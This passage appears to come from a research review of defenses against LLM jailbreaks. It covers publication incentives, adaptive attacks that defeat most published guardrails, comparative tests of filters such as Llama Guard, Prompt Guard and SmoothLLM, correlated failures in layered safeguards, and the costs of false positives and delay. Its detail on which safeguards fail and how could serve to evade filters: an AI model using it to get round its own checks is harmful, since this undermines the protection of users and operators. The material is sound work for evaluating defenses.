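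Two of the three researchers who wrote these accounts work at Valeo.ai, a company laboratory, so they probably know the employer's side well. They describe a common compromise in which a company releases a trained model and the code to run it, but not the training code. That would suit many adopters of a guard model if the license allows commercial use.

Researchers have good reason to withhold harmful test data, but seldom the rest of their work. For example, a filter that blocks jailbreaks may come with hundreds of test prompts that still work against other models. The researchers could publish the filter and restrict access to the prompts. USENIX expects authors to separate sensitive material in this way, and the archives it recommends let them approve individual requests for sensitive files.

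Hicsonmez and colleagues give little weight to the excuse that code needs polishing, because messy code also casts doubt on the results. They are also skeptical of withholding code to protect a lead. Secrecy gains only a little time if the paper has enough detail for others to rebuild the method, and a paper without that detail has little scientific value. Their argument is sound as a standard for publication, but the incentive to withhold code remains because a few months may be all that a company or a doctoral student needs.

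The last reason in the table could matter more for defenses than for most research. An attacker who has the code can search it for weaknesses, and a public failure harms the authors' reputation. If nobody can run the defense, its good published results go unchallenged. Whether authors think this way is unknown.

### Attack papers and defense papers

Incentives may also affect what researchers choose to study. Zhang argues that AI security rewards people for finding weaknesses more than for fixing them. As evidence, Zhang counted the papers cited in 16 systematization of knowledge (SoK) papers on AI security and privacy. After removing duplicates, there were 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, or 1.24 attack papers per defense paper. Another 21 surveys leaned further toward attacks, with an average ratio of 2.15 among the 15 for which Zhang could calculate one.

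The ratio depends heavily on where the papers appeared:

| Venue | Attack papers per defense paper |
|---|---|
| All security venues | 2.10 (189 to 90) |
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | 3.00 |
| NDSS | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | 1.95 |
| All AI venues | 1.12 (332 to 297) |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |
| CVPR (computer vision) | 4.64 |

Zhang's explanation begins with novelty. An attack paper can contribute by breaking one new system or applying a known technique to a new target, and every new model is another target. Showing one new effect isn't enough for a defense paper, because reviewers want to know whether the defense still works once attackers adapt.

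Reviewers also judge defenses more strictly than attacks. An attack succeeds if it breaks one version of one model, even under favorable conditions. Some attacks that reconstruct private training data, for instance, work best when the model learns from a single example at a time. Reviewers expect a defense to work across many models and attacks without making the system slow or less useful, and a single counterexample can refute it.

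Other pressures also favor attacks over defenses. A surprising failure makes a clearer story than a gradual improvement, and a later paper can overturn a defense's main claim. Attacks are also often easier to demonstrate. For example, a laboratory can show that a chip leaks information about a model, but fixing the leak may require redesigned hardware.

Zhang considers two objections. The first is that an attack-heavy literature may be what the field needs, because researchers must understand how systems fail before they can protect them. Zhang accepts this for new areas but not for those with years of attack research behind them. If the imbalance came from early exploration, it should have shrunk as the field matured, but it widened between 2017 and 2022. The apparent narrowing after 2022 is hard to interpret because SoK papers lag behind recent work. This reply is weaker for language models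 than for image classifiers, since agents with access to email or a browser have created new ways to attack a system.

The second objection is that the field needs better ways to turn existing defenses into real protection, not more defense papers. Zhang concedes that this may be right in some areas, and broadens the proposal to include deployment engineering, maintenance and ways for companies to share what they learn. But Zhang thinks private engineering can't replace public research, because outsiders can't examine it or build on it. Zhang ends with broad aims, such as more realistic evaluation and more institutional support for mitigation, and leaves the design of specific incentives to future work.

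The count is better evidence that an imbalance exists than that reviewers cause it by holding defenses to a higher standard. If they did, they would probably reject a larger share of defenses than of comparable attacks, but Zhang's list of citations includes no data on rejected papers. Researchers may instead submit fewer defenses to security conferences, or SoK papers may cite attacks more readily.

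The choice of SoK papers also affects the venue ratios. One covers certified robustness, which uses mathematical proofs to show that small changes to an input can't alter a model's output. It cites 19 attacks and 162 defenses, which make up 29 percent of all defense citations before duplicates are removed. Another, on black-box attacks, cites 172 attacks and five defenses. Much of the certified robustness work probably appeared at machine learning conferences, so the surplus of defenses at NeurIPS and ICML may be weak evidence about language models.

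Even with these problems, a shortage of defense papers is a poor explanation for low use. Zhang's sample contains 297 defenses from AI venues, more than three times as many as from security venues. The SoK paper on jailbreak guardrails cites 58 defenses and 35 attacks. The four surveys of language models in Zhang's collection cite more attacks than defenses, 156 to 86 (some papers may be counted more than once), but each still cites between eight and 31 defenses. A company looking for a filter has plenty of candidates. If it needs only one or two, doubling the number of papers would mostly increase the number it doesn't use.

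Incentives could still explain low use by affecting the kind of defense researchers build. An author can satisfy reviewers with a new method and good results, even if the method is awkward to install or protects a model that few people use. Zhang's account of strict evaluation can also be tested. If reviewers do demand that defenses work on many models and against adaptive attackers, published defenses should hold up well when outsiders attack them.

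### Submission volume and review load

Reviewers could inspect code more closely if they had fewer papers to read. CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together accepted 6,037 papers in 2021 and 15,328 in 2025, according to Hicsonmez and colleagues. These conferences receive far more papers than they accept. The 168 papers in SAI's audit of ICML 2026 were the top 0.7 percent of submissions, which implies that ICML alone received roughly 24,000.

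Even small checks take a lot of time at this scale. Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that reviewers rerun only the script that turns a model's outputs into the paper's scores. Five experienced reviewers needed about five minutes for a short script and 45 minutes to an hour for a longer one. With 24,000 submissions, checking one longer script per paper would take at least 18,000 hours. Running the full code would take about 48,000 hours if each repository needed the two hours that the safety benchmarks did. Checking only accepted papers takes much less time, which helps explain why artifact evaluation comes so late.

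Preprint submissions are also growing quickly. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. The artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold over the two years, according to Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's response.

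arXiv has capped submissions since October 1, 2026. Each person can submit up to two papers per calendar month and have up to three active submissions at a time. Boboris calls the policy a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were taking up much of the moderators' time with low-quality papers. arXiv had also seen more "salami papers", in which researchers divide one study into several articles.

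The cap could give prolific authors a reason to combine thin papers into fuller ones. The effect may be small, because the limit applies only to the person who submits. The science blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to avoid it by having different members submit. Avasthi objects that the policy ties the pace of published science to how much time volunteer moderators have. For defenses, the cap does not change the main incentive, since a paper with no code counts the same toward the limit as one with a well-kept repository.

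As researchers publish more papers, each defense also gets less attention. If the number of defenses doubles but outside testers and company engineers have no more time to examine them, the share they can examine falls by half.

### Whether rules change what authors do

Many papers at machine learning conferences still come without public code, even though releasing it is encouraged. Based on yearly counts by Hicsonmez and colleagues, the combined share of accepted papers with public code at CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose from 39 percent in 2021 to 48 percent in 2024, and stayed there in 2025. The researchers describe a marked decline at every conference in 2025, but their table shows a slight rise at ICML, from 43.7 to 44.5 percent. The clearest drop was at ICCV, from 48 percent in 2023 to 41 percent in 2025. Coakley and colleagues found a higher rate for AI conferences in 2024, 69 percent,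 probably in part because Hicsonmez and colleagues counted only repositories that they could download and that contained code.

Security conferences, which have a stronger tradition of artifact evaluation, may do somewhat better. Rani started with 2,268 papers from the four leading ones between 2023 and 2025. Of these, 84 percent had a usable link to an artifact, and 61 percent had source code that Rani could retrieve. Most of those papers came from conferences that didn't require release, so USENIX Security's release requirement can't be the whole explanation.

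*Not All Those Who Share Are Lost* (Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of such rules, covering close to 9,000 papers from the same four conferences since 2000. Sharing rose steadily over the period, but recent policy changes didn't consistently coincide with further increases. They did coincide with a clear move to more stable hosting, which is a benefit because about 20 percent of the artifacts in the study of computer systems papers had disappeared within four years, mostly from personal and academic websites.

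Counts of evaluated artifacts don't isolate the effect of rules. ReproDB's *Systems vs. Security* lists 2,170 artifacts from security conferences and 861 from systems conferences between 2017 and 2026. The number grew faster in security, but ReproDB attributes much of the gap to new venues being added rather than to growth at each venue.

Evidence on measures milder than a mandate is also hard to interpret. In the study of systems papers, authors shared artifacts for about 43 percent of papers at conferences that evaluated artifacts, compared with 30 percent overall, but those conferences may attract authors who would share anyway. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) found that 29.2 percent of medical papers citing a newer reporting guideline shared code, compared with 11.4 percent of those citing the older one. Code sharing was rising in that field, so the guideline may explain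 only part of the difference. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) cites other studies in support of requiring a separate statement about code and data and checking it during review.

Few people have taken part in optional reproducibility tracks. When NeurIPS invited outsiders to reproduce its papers in 2019, it received 173 entries, though it had accepted 1,427 papers. Sources also disagree about whether artifact evaluation helps. Keita and Homan cite Olszewski and colleagues as finding no significant improvement in whether code was available or worked after evaluation committees began, but Rani cites the same study as evidence that evaluation makes reproduction more successful.

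Rules seem to work best on things that a committee checks, such as whether an archive exists. *Position Paper*, which argues for shared and continually updated artifacts in security research, says that evaluation has made artifacts better and more available but has not yet increased reuse. Evaluators also do not normally check whether code would be safe in a product. Rani describes an artifact that builds system commands from an address supplied by its user. This is harmless in a laboratory where the researchers choose the address, but if a company put the code online, an attacker could use it to run commands on the company's server.

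New proposals to make results more trustworthy wouldn't necessarily help adopters either. Keita and Homan want conferences to require signed records showing that a computation produced the reported numbers, and Hicsonmez and colleagues want reviewers to inspect experiment logs. Both would make it harder to invent results but still let authors keep their code private. A rule like USENIX Security's would be more useful to someone trying to install a defense, but that is a security conference, and most of the defenses in Zhang's sample appeared at AI venues.

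## How defenses fare when other researchers test them

Many published defenses fail when other researchers attack them, despite the strict reviewing that Zhang describes. The results depend heavily on which attacks and models these researchers choose, and on whether they adapt their attacks to the defense.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Suppose that researchers try 100 known jailbreaks on a filter and it stops 98 of them. A determined attacker's chance of success is much higher than 2 percent, because nothing limits the attacker to one attempt. If each new attempt had a 2 percent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 would work is

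1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87 percent. An adaptive attacker should do better still, by learning from each failure what the filter blocks.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, show that a safeguard can stop existing attacks but fail against ones adapted to it. They tested seven safeguards, one at a time, on Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model with weak safety training. A filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability stopped every prompt from an existing attack that they reused unchanged, but none of the 100 prompts they optimized to get past it. An activation probe caught 89 of 100 harmful requests in plain wording and none of the adapted ones.

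Even an adaptive test only measures resistance to the attack it uses. The best of the seven safeguards, a guard model, cut one attack's success rate from 74 to 3 percent. A different attack succeeded 19 percent of the time against the same guard model, using about a thirtieth of the search effort.

Many authors test their own defenses less severely than this. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe two common shortcuts that make a defense look stronger than it is. Some authors reuse a fixed set of malicious prompts that worked on older models. Others run a general-purpose automated attack without adjusting it to the defense, and give it little computing power.

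Better tests require a lot of computation and skilled labor. One standard automated attack makes about 256,000 queries to a model to produce a single attack prompt. A thorough test also needs human attackers, because skilled people still find jailbreaks that automated methods miss. Researchers have little reason to test their own defenses this thoroughly, since a successful attack could keep their paper from being published.

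Image classifier researchers had the same problem earlier. They published defenses against adversarial examples at leading conferences, and others regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. Algorithms that needed little compute broke these defenses far more reliably than people could, which at least made strong tests practical. Defenses against poisoned training data and methods for making a model forget information have a similar record. Nasr and colleagues believe adaptive testing of language model defenses is now worse than it was for image classifiers a decade ago.

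"The Attacker Moves Second" tested 12 recent language model defenses with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks got past most of the defenses more than 90 percent of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers chose the 12 to cover a range of techniques and assumed an attacker with ample computing power, so the result doesn't show what share of all defenses an ordinary attacker would beat.

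### Comparisons of several defenses

Attack success rates from separate papers are hard to compare because each team picks its own model, attacks and test questions. Two recent studies tested several defenses under the same conditions.

Wang, Ji and colleagues listed 45 guardrails against jailbreaks and tested nine of them, four in two versions. They ran nine attacks on Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model. Without a guardrail, the attacks succeeded 23.7 percent of the time on average. The best guardrail, a version of GuardReasoner that reasons about a request before the model receives it, reduced this to 13.5 percent. The rate rose to 30.3 percent with SmoothLLM, which runs several altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote.

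Much of the remaining attack success came from a single multi-turn attack, which runs over a whole conversation. It succeeded 91 percent of the time without a guardrail and at least 85 percent of the time against every guardrail except one, which held it to 64 percent. If that attack is left out, GuardReasoner cut the average success rate from about 15 percent to under 4 percent. GuardReasoner therefore looks mediocre or very good depending on whether testers include that attack. Only three of the nine attacks adapted to the system they targeted, so the figure of under 4 percent may be too low.

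The researchers also tested the guardrails that are themselves language models on 203 prompt injections. The guardrails caught some of the injections, but not reliably. A company that installs a jailbreak filter shouldn't assume that the filter also protects an agent that reads outside material.

The study's overall ranking gives equal weight to five measures, including delay and memory use. Prompt Guard, a small guard model from Meta, came first even though it let 60 percent of attacks past. Some of the researchers who ran the comparison had also created SelfDefend, and one version of it came third.

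Xu and colleagues tested fewer defenses against more attacks. They chose five of the 20 defenses on their list and ran 13 attacks on two small open-weight models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Their measure is the defense success rate, the proportion by which a defense reduces successful attacks:

defense success rate = (α − α_d) / α

Here α is the attack success rate without the defense and α_d is the rate with it. For example, one multi-turn attack succeeded 68 percent of the time against the undefended Llama model. Circuit breakers had a defense success rate of 24 percent against it, so the attack still succeeded about 51 percent of the time.

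The table averages the published rates over the 13 attacks, giving each attack the same weight.

| Defense | How it works | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Worst single result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Reminder | Adds safety instructions to the prompt | 31% | 91% | 0% |
| Llama Guard | Checks text with a guard model | 69% | 58% | 0% |
| Hidden State Guard | Looks for signs of an attack in the activations | 88% | 92% | 20% |
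| Aligner | Rewrites answers with a second model | 45% | 39% | 0% |
| Circuit breakers | Trains the model to interrupt harmful internal states | 71% | 77% | 23% |

A defense's results on one model are a weak guide to its results on another. Self-Reminder's instructions stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on Llama, but fewer than a third on Mistral. Xu and colleagues suggest that Mistral has weaker safety training for the instructions to reinforce. Hidden State Guard was the most consistent across models, but it needs access to their activations.

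Some of the high defense success rates also rest on few successful attacks. One attack worked only 11 percent of the time on the undefended Llama model, so a perfect rate there means preventing 11 successes in 100 attempts.

### Whether layered defenses fail together

The benefit of combining imperfect defenses depends on whether they miss the same attacks. Suppose two filters each miss 100 out of 1,000 attacks. If their errors are independent, the second filter misses 10 of the 100 attacks that the first one missed, so only 10 get past both. But an attack that gets past one filter may be more likely than most to get past the other. If both filters miss the same 100 attacks, the second one adds nothing and all 100 get through.

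The general formula for two filters that check the same input is

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the filters' misses. For two filters that each miss 10 percent, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. A correlation of 0.5 gives a joint miss rate of 5.5 percent, more than five times the rate for independent filters.

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that security researchers routinely recommend layering safeguards without measuring whether they tend to fail on the same requests. They tried to measure this by attacking each of their seven safeguards separately with 100 harmful requests, and ran the full set of attacks three times. A request that got past one safeguard tended to get past the others too, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.65. These figures exclude the guard model, which blocked almost everything.

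The safeguards may have had little to do with that, even though it looks like a shared blind spot. Two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.62. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, and this difference accounted for 71 percent of the association between safeguards. The study could not show either that any two safeguards share a weakness beyond this or that they fail independently.

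The researchers then attacked combinations of safeguards. None of the four pairs they tried did better than its stronger member alone. Attacks succeeded on 57 percent of requests with all six weaker safeguards in place, compared with 65 percent for the best of the six alone. If the combination had stopped every request that at least one of the six stopped in separate tests, attacks would have succeeded on 47 percent.

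Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47 and 57 percent to interactions between the layers. Chance variation between runs probably explains part of it. The attack succeeded on 74 percent of requests against the undefended model, but which requests succeeded varied from run to run. With a correlation of 0.62, the formula above implies that two runs would both succeed on only about 67 percent of requests. Combining results from separate runs therefore makes a set of layers look stronger than it is, and would do so even if the layers did nothing.

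The four pairs are also a poor test of layering in general. Five of the six weaker safeguards hardly reduced the attack's success on their own, so a second safeguard had little protection to add to. With the guard model put back, the attack succeeded 2.3 percent of the time against all seven safeguards, but its success rate against the guard model alone was already down to 3 percent, and the difference is too small to be meaningful. It is still unknown whether two good filters of different kinds catch each other's misses. The researchers acknowledge that their method is of little use for studying safeguards that work well, because there are too few failures to correlate.

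Together, the seven layers left 83 percent of harmless requests unanswered, compared with 26 percent for the guard model alone and 8 percent for the undefended model. These requests were built to resemble harmful ones, so the rate for ordinary users would probably be lower.

On Llama-2-7B, a model that refuses much more readily, attacks got past the six weaker safeguards on 6.3 percent of requests, compared with 5.3 percent for the best single safeguard. Both models are small and old, and the study covers only single-turn jailbreaks.

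### Evidence that attack papers overstate the danger

Some outside tests make defenses look much better. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that attack papers can exaggerate how well attacks work because they usually test a model without the input and output filters that a real service may have. The team ran ten published attacks across seven models and passed the prompts and answers through six filters.

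At least one filter detected nearly every attack technique. One attack succeeded on 98 percent of requests against Mistral-7B without a filter. OpenAI's moderation service missed both the prompt and the answer in 28 percent of cases, Llama Guard in 8 percent, and o3, a general reasoning model used as a filter, in 1 percent. Llama Guard missed only 4 percent of cases in a multi-turn attack, but a different multi-turn attack beat it more than 90 percent of the time in the comparison by Wang, Ji and colleagues.

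A company has to choose its filters before it knows which attack is coming, so it can't count on having one that will catch it. OpenAI's moderation service missed more than 40 percent of cases in one attack on every model tested with that attack. GradSafe, a filter that uses a model's gradients (a measure of how its parameters would change in training), missed almost all of that attack's cases.

To measure false positives, the team paired each of its 417 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, such as a tutorial on the history of bomb technology. Prompt Guard flagged every harmless request, so its near-perfect detection of attacks doesn't show that it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Llama Guard did better at this, catching 96 percent of plainly worded harmful requests and flagging only 6 percent of the harmless ones. The o3 filter caught 99 percent of the same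 harmful requests and flagged 14 percent of the harmless ones.

The team ran the attacks as published, without adapting them to the filters, so the results are compatible with the adaptive tests. A copied jailbreak will probably fail against a service with a decent filter, but an attacker who studies the filter has a much better chance. Copied jailbreaks are therefore less dangerous than they appear in attack papers that leave out filters, and defense papers that test only against them understate the danger from attackers who adapt.

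### How often researchers reuse a defense

Other teams chose to test most of the defenses in these comparisons, and many published defenses may never be tested this way. No one seems to have counted how often researchers replicate a language model defense or use it as a baseline, but the comparisons show that testers are selective. Wang, Ji and colleagues tested nine of the 45 guardrails they list, and Xu and colleagues tested five of 20 defenses.

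Public code probably affects which defenses other researchers choose to test. All five defenses that Xu and colleagues tested have public code, as do 16 of the 20 on their list. That 80 percent is far higher than the 44 percent for language model safety papers in general, probably because well-known work is more likely to appear on such lists.

Shared toolkits should make defenses easier to reuse. *AISafetyLab* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reimplements 16 defenses so that others can run them through one interface. Three retrain the model, and the other 13 work while it is in use. Earlier toolkits concentrated on attacks.

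Researchers seem to reuse test questions more readily than defenses. Wang, Ji and colleagues, Xin and colleagues, and Alotaibi and Ahmed all used requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that pairs 100 harmful requests with matching harmless ones. The defenses they chose overlap much less.

Taken together, *AISafetyLab* and the comparisons by Wang, Ji and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Xin and colleagues cover 27 different methods, if near-identical filters for improbable text count as one. Twenty of the 27 appear in only one of the four projects:

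| Method | Number of the four projects that tested it |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Prompt Guard | 3 |
| Filters for improbable text, SmoothLLM, GradSafe, Self-Reminder, Aligner | 2 |
| 20 other methods | 1 |

Together, the four projects tested 13 of the 45 guardrails listed by Wang, Ji and colleagues. Other researchers may have used some of the remaining 32 as baselines in papers about their own methods, so the true rate of reuse may be higher. The two most popular methods are both guard models that Meta released with trained weights. Having the weights saves testers a lot of work, though Meta's prominence may also have contributed to the models' popularity.

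Zhang and colleagues tested their 16 reimplemented defenses on Vicuna-7B with 13 attacks and 50 harmful instructions. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded 61 percent of the time on average. Several defenses reduced that rate sharply by refusing too much, and one of them refused 99.6 percent of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Only Aligner and Prompt Guard cut the rate by more than half while refusing fewer than 10 percent of those questions.

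Neither result carried over well to other studies. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Aligner stopped, on average, fewer than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Prompt Guard stopped every attack in *AISafetyLab* without adding any refusals, but it missed 60 percent of attacks in another comparison and flagged every harmless request in a third. One possible reason is that Prompt Guard sorts text into three classes (benign, injection and jailbreak), and each team has to decide whether to block text labeled as an injection. Researchers who use Prompt Guard as a baseline could reach opposite conclusions depending on which study they take its score from.

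## What a defense costs the service that runs it

A defense can do well in outside tests and still be too expensive to use. Most services receive far more harmless requests than attacks but have to run the defense on every request. The burden therefore falls mainly on ordinary users and on whoever pays for the computers.

### How researchers measure the cost

A defense can block harmless requests, delay answers, use more computing power, and make the model worse at ordinary tasks.

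The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a defense wrongly blocks. Researchers often measure it on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. One common test, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that a model could avoid false refusals by answering everything, so the test needs the unsafe prompts too.

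Delay is usually reported as an average, which can hide a few very slow answers, so some developers report the 95th percentile, the time within which 95 percent of requests finish. Researchers measure added computing by counting extra model calls, extra tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) or extra memory on the graphics processor. A defense can add little delay but a lot of computing. SelfDefend, for example, checks a request with a second model while the first one is answering. This adds almost no delay, but the service has to pay to run both models.

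Researchers measure how much ability a model loses to a defense by giving the model the same ordinary test, such as a set of math problems, with and without the defense.

Nobody seems to have counted how many defense papers report these costs. Wang, Ji and colleagues write that evaluations of guardrails frequently overlook computing costs and false positives. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared four original defense papers and six benchmarks and found that they typically covered only some of the side effects, though four papers are too few to estimate a rate. *The Price of Safety* (2026) describes a similar gap for defenses that protect an agent's stored memories from tampering. Most of those papers report the attack success rate, and a few also give a single figure for usefulness.

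### Why a 1 percent false positive rate can be too high

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter that catches 95 percent of the harmful requests blocks 950 of them. If its false positive rate is 1 percent, it also blocks 99,990 harmless requests, so fewer than 1 in 100 blocked requests are harmful. At a false positive rate of 0.05 percent, it blocks about 5,000 harmless requests.

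The share of blocked requests that really are harmful is called the filter's precision:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

b is the share of all requests that are harmful (the base rate), r is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags (the false positive rate). The table keeps r at 95 percent and varies b and f.

| Harmful share of requests | False positive rate | Harmful requests blocked per day | Harmless requests blocked per day | Precision |
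|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 950 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 950 | about 5,000 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9,500 | 99,900 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 95,000 | 99,000 | 49% |

Precision depends mostly on the base rate and the false positive rate. Catching every harmful request instead of 95 percent would raise precision in the first row only from 0.94 to 0.99 percent. The base rate here is an assumption, and the real rate will differ between a homework helper and a tool for security researchers.

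Laboratory tests can understate the share of blocked prompts that are harmless, because they often contain about as many harmful prompts as harmless ones. On 1,000 of each, a filter that catches 95 percent of harmful prompts and wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless ones would block 950 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones, so about 99 percent of the blocked prompts would be harmful.

Many tests are also too small to show whether a filter is good enough. A filter that flags none of XSTest's 250 safe prompts could still have a false positive rate of about 1.2 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.05 percent takes about 6,000 safe prompts with none flagged.

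The measured false positive rate also depends on the prompts used. Wang, Ji and colleagues tested guardrails on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, and on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts look toxic. The highest rate for any guardrail was 8.3 percent on AlpacaEval and 22.1 percent on OR-Bench. The OR-Bench figure probably overstates false positives for a typical service, but it may be closer to what a nurse asking about drug doses would see.

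### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) presents a defense against attacks that add a string of odd characters to a harmful request. An automated search finds a string that makes the model comply, but changing 10 percent of the string's characters can cut the attack's success rate below 1 percent.

SmoothLLM uses this fragility in four steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly alter a small percentage of the characters in each.
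2. Have the model answer every copy.
3. Check whether each answer is a successful jailbreak, and take a majority vote.
4. Return a randomly chosen answer that agrees with the majority.

To run the defense, the service makes N model calls for each request instead of one, and N is typically no more than 20. With N = 10, a service that gets 10 million requests a day would have to produce 100 million answers a day.

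The delay grows much less than the number of calls. With one method of altering characters, the running time on Vicuna rose from 3.7 seconds for two copies to 4.2 seconds for ten, probably because the processor handled the copies in parallel. A busy service would save less this way, because it could otherwise use that capacity to answer other users.

Robey and colleagues argue that most of the computing burden falls on the attacker, who needs hundreds of thousands of queries to find one string. They compare one attack with one defended prompt, but the service also has to defend harmless prompts. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and the defense calls the model 10 times per request (N = 10), the service makes 90,000 extra calls for each harmful request. The attacker can also reuse a string that works.

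SmoothLLM also makes the model less accurate, since the model answers a garbled question. On PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense where guessing scores about 50 percent, Llama 2 scored 76.7 percent without the defense and 70.3 percent with it. The defense altered 5 percent of the characters in each of 20 copies of the question, using the gentlest kind of alteration tested, which changes one continuous stretch of text. On OpenBookQA, a science test, the same settings reduced Llama 2's score from 33.8 to 25.6 percent.

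Using fewer copies saves computing power but lowers accuracy further. The version highlighted in the paper uses only two copies and replaces 10 percent of the characters at scattered positions, which cut the attack success rate on Llama 2 from 52 to about 3 percent. Even when only 5 percent of the characters were replaced, using two copies reduced the PIQA score to 55.1 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

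A variant of the defense recovers much of the lost accuracy but needs one more model call. If the vote finds no jailbreak, the service returns the model's answer to the original prompt. This variant matched the undefended model on a test of following instructions and resisted attacks about as well as the original defense.

Other researchers have judged SmoothLLM less favorably. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), which proposes a rival method, describes the trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance as unfavorable when a defense alters individual characters. In the comparison by Wang, Ji and colleagues, attacks succeeded more often with SmoothLLM than with no guardrail, and the published scores imply that it also flagged at least 11 percent of OR-Bench's harmless prompts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that it did little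 against plainly worded harmful requests, which don't rely on a fragile string of characters that it could disrupt. Mistral-7B still answered 27.5 percent of these requests, down from 28 percent without the defense.

### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, a method meant to provide a guarantee that holds even against attacks nobody has invented yet. It relies on a safety filter that can recognize a plainly worded harmful request. If an attacker adds text to such a request, deleting that text recovers the original, which the filter can then catch.

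In its simplest form, the method protects against text added at the end of a prompt. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed d tokens. If the filter flags any version, the service blocks the request. Adding up to d tokens to the end of a request that the filter flags cannot defeat this method, because one of the shortened versions is the original request.

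The method stops as soon as the filter flags something, so a harmful prompt may need only a few checks. A harmless prompt needs all d + 1 unless the filter flags it by mistake. Almost all of a normal service's traffic is harmless and would therefore need every check.

Protection against text added elsewhere in the prompt takes many more checks. These are the numbers for a prompt of 100 tokens:

| Attack covered by the guarantee | Versions to check | Filter calls |
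|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | The prompt and 20 shortened versions | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | Every way of deleting one such block | 1,811 |
| Up to 6 separate tokens anywhere | Every way of deleting up to 6 tokens | About 1.27 billion |

Kumar and colleagues reduced the computing time by replacing Llama 2 with DistilBERT, a small language model that they trained as a classifier. It checked a prompt for an added block of up to 30 tokens in 0.3 seconds. Checking for six tokens scattered through the prompt took 28 seconds, evidently on prompts much shorter than 100 tokens. Kumar and colleagues knew of no existing attack that scattered tokens, so the slowest guarantee covered a threat that was still hypothetical.

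Each extra check is another chance to flag a harmless prompt. When it erased up to 20 tokens from the end, the Llama 2 version of erase-and-check passed 97 percent of safe prompts. If the same rate held for the service with 10 million requests a day, it would block about 300,000 harmless ones. The DistilBERT version passed 98 percent, but the researchers tested it on only 120 safe prompts. Unlike SmoothLLM, erase-and-check doesn't alter the prompts it allows, so it doesn't make the model's answers worse.

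Most of the computing time goes toward guaranteeing that attacks are caught. A version that checks a random 30 percent of the shortened prompts caught more than 90 percent of attacks in under 0.03 seconds, but an attacker could get past it by luck. Even the full version's guarantee doesn't cover attacks that reword the request instead of adding to it.

*SecurityLingua* (2025), which proposes a competing defense, reports that both SmoothLLM and erase-and-check cause significant delays. It ranks erase-and-check as the most effective defense after its own. The original papers on the two methods describe laboratory experiments and report no use in a product.

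### Trade-offs between safety, delay and usefulness

A slower defense isn't necessarily safer. Xu and colleagues measured delays of 0.21 seconds for circuit breakers, 0.82 for Llama Guard, 1.36 for Self-Reminder, 3.23 for Hidden State Guard and 29.68 for Aligner. Aligner, the slowest, also stopped the smallest share of attacks on Llama-3-8B. Most of the five had little effect on math and logic tasks.

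Extra processing time sometimes improves protection. GuardReasoner's reasoning made it the most effective guardrail in the comparison by Wang, Ji and colleagues, but also one of the slowest, and it used the most memory. Most other guardrails added no more than about half a second. Some input filters even saved time on attacks because they blocked a request before the model began to answer, but a service that receives one harmful request in 10,000 would save very little time overall.

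Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, tested how much reasoning helps when a general-purpose model acts as the filter. They gave four models short instructions, detailed instructions, or detailed instructions plus a request to reason step by step. On WildJailbreak, a public set of attacks, detailed instructions raised GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines precision and the share of attacks caught, from 0.82 to 0.91, but they also increased its average delay across all the attack sets from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds. Adding step-by-step reasoning increased the delay to 4.8 seconds and lowered the score slightly. Reasoning also lowered the WildJailbreak scores of two of the other three models, though it helped three of the four on very long prompts.

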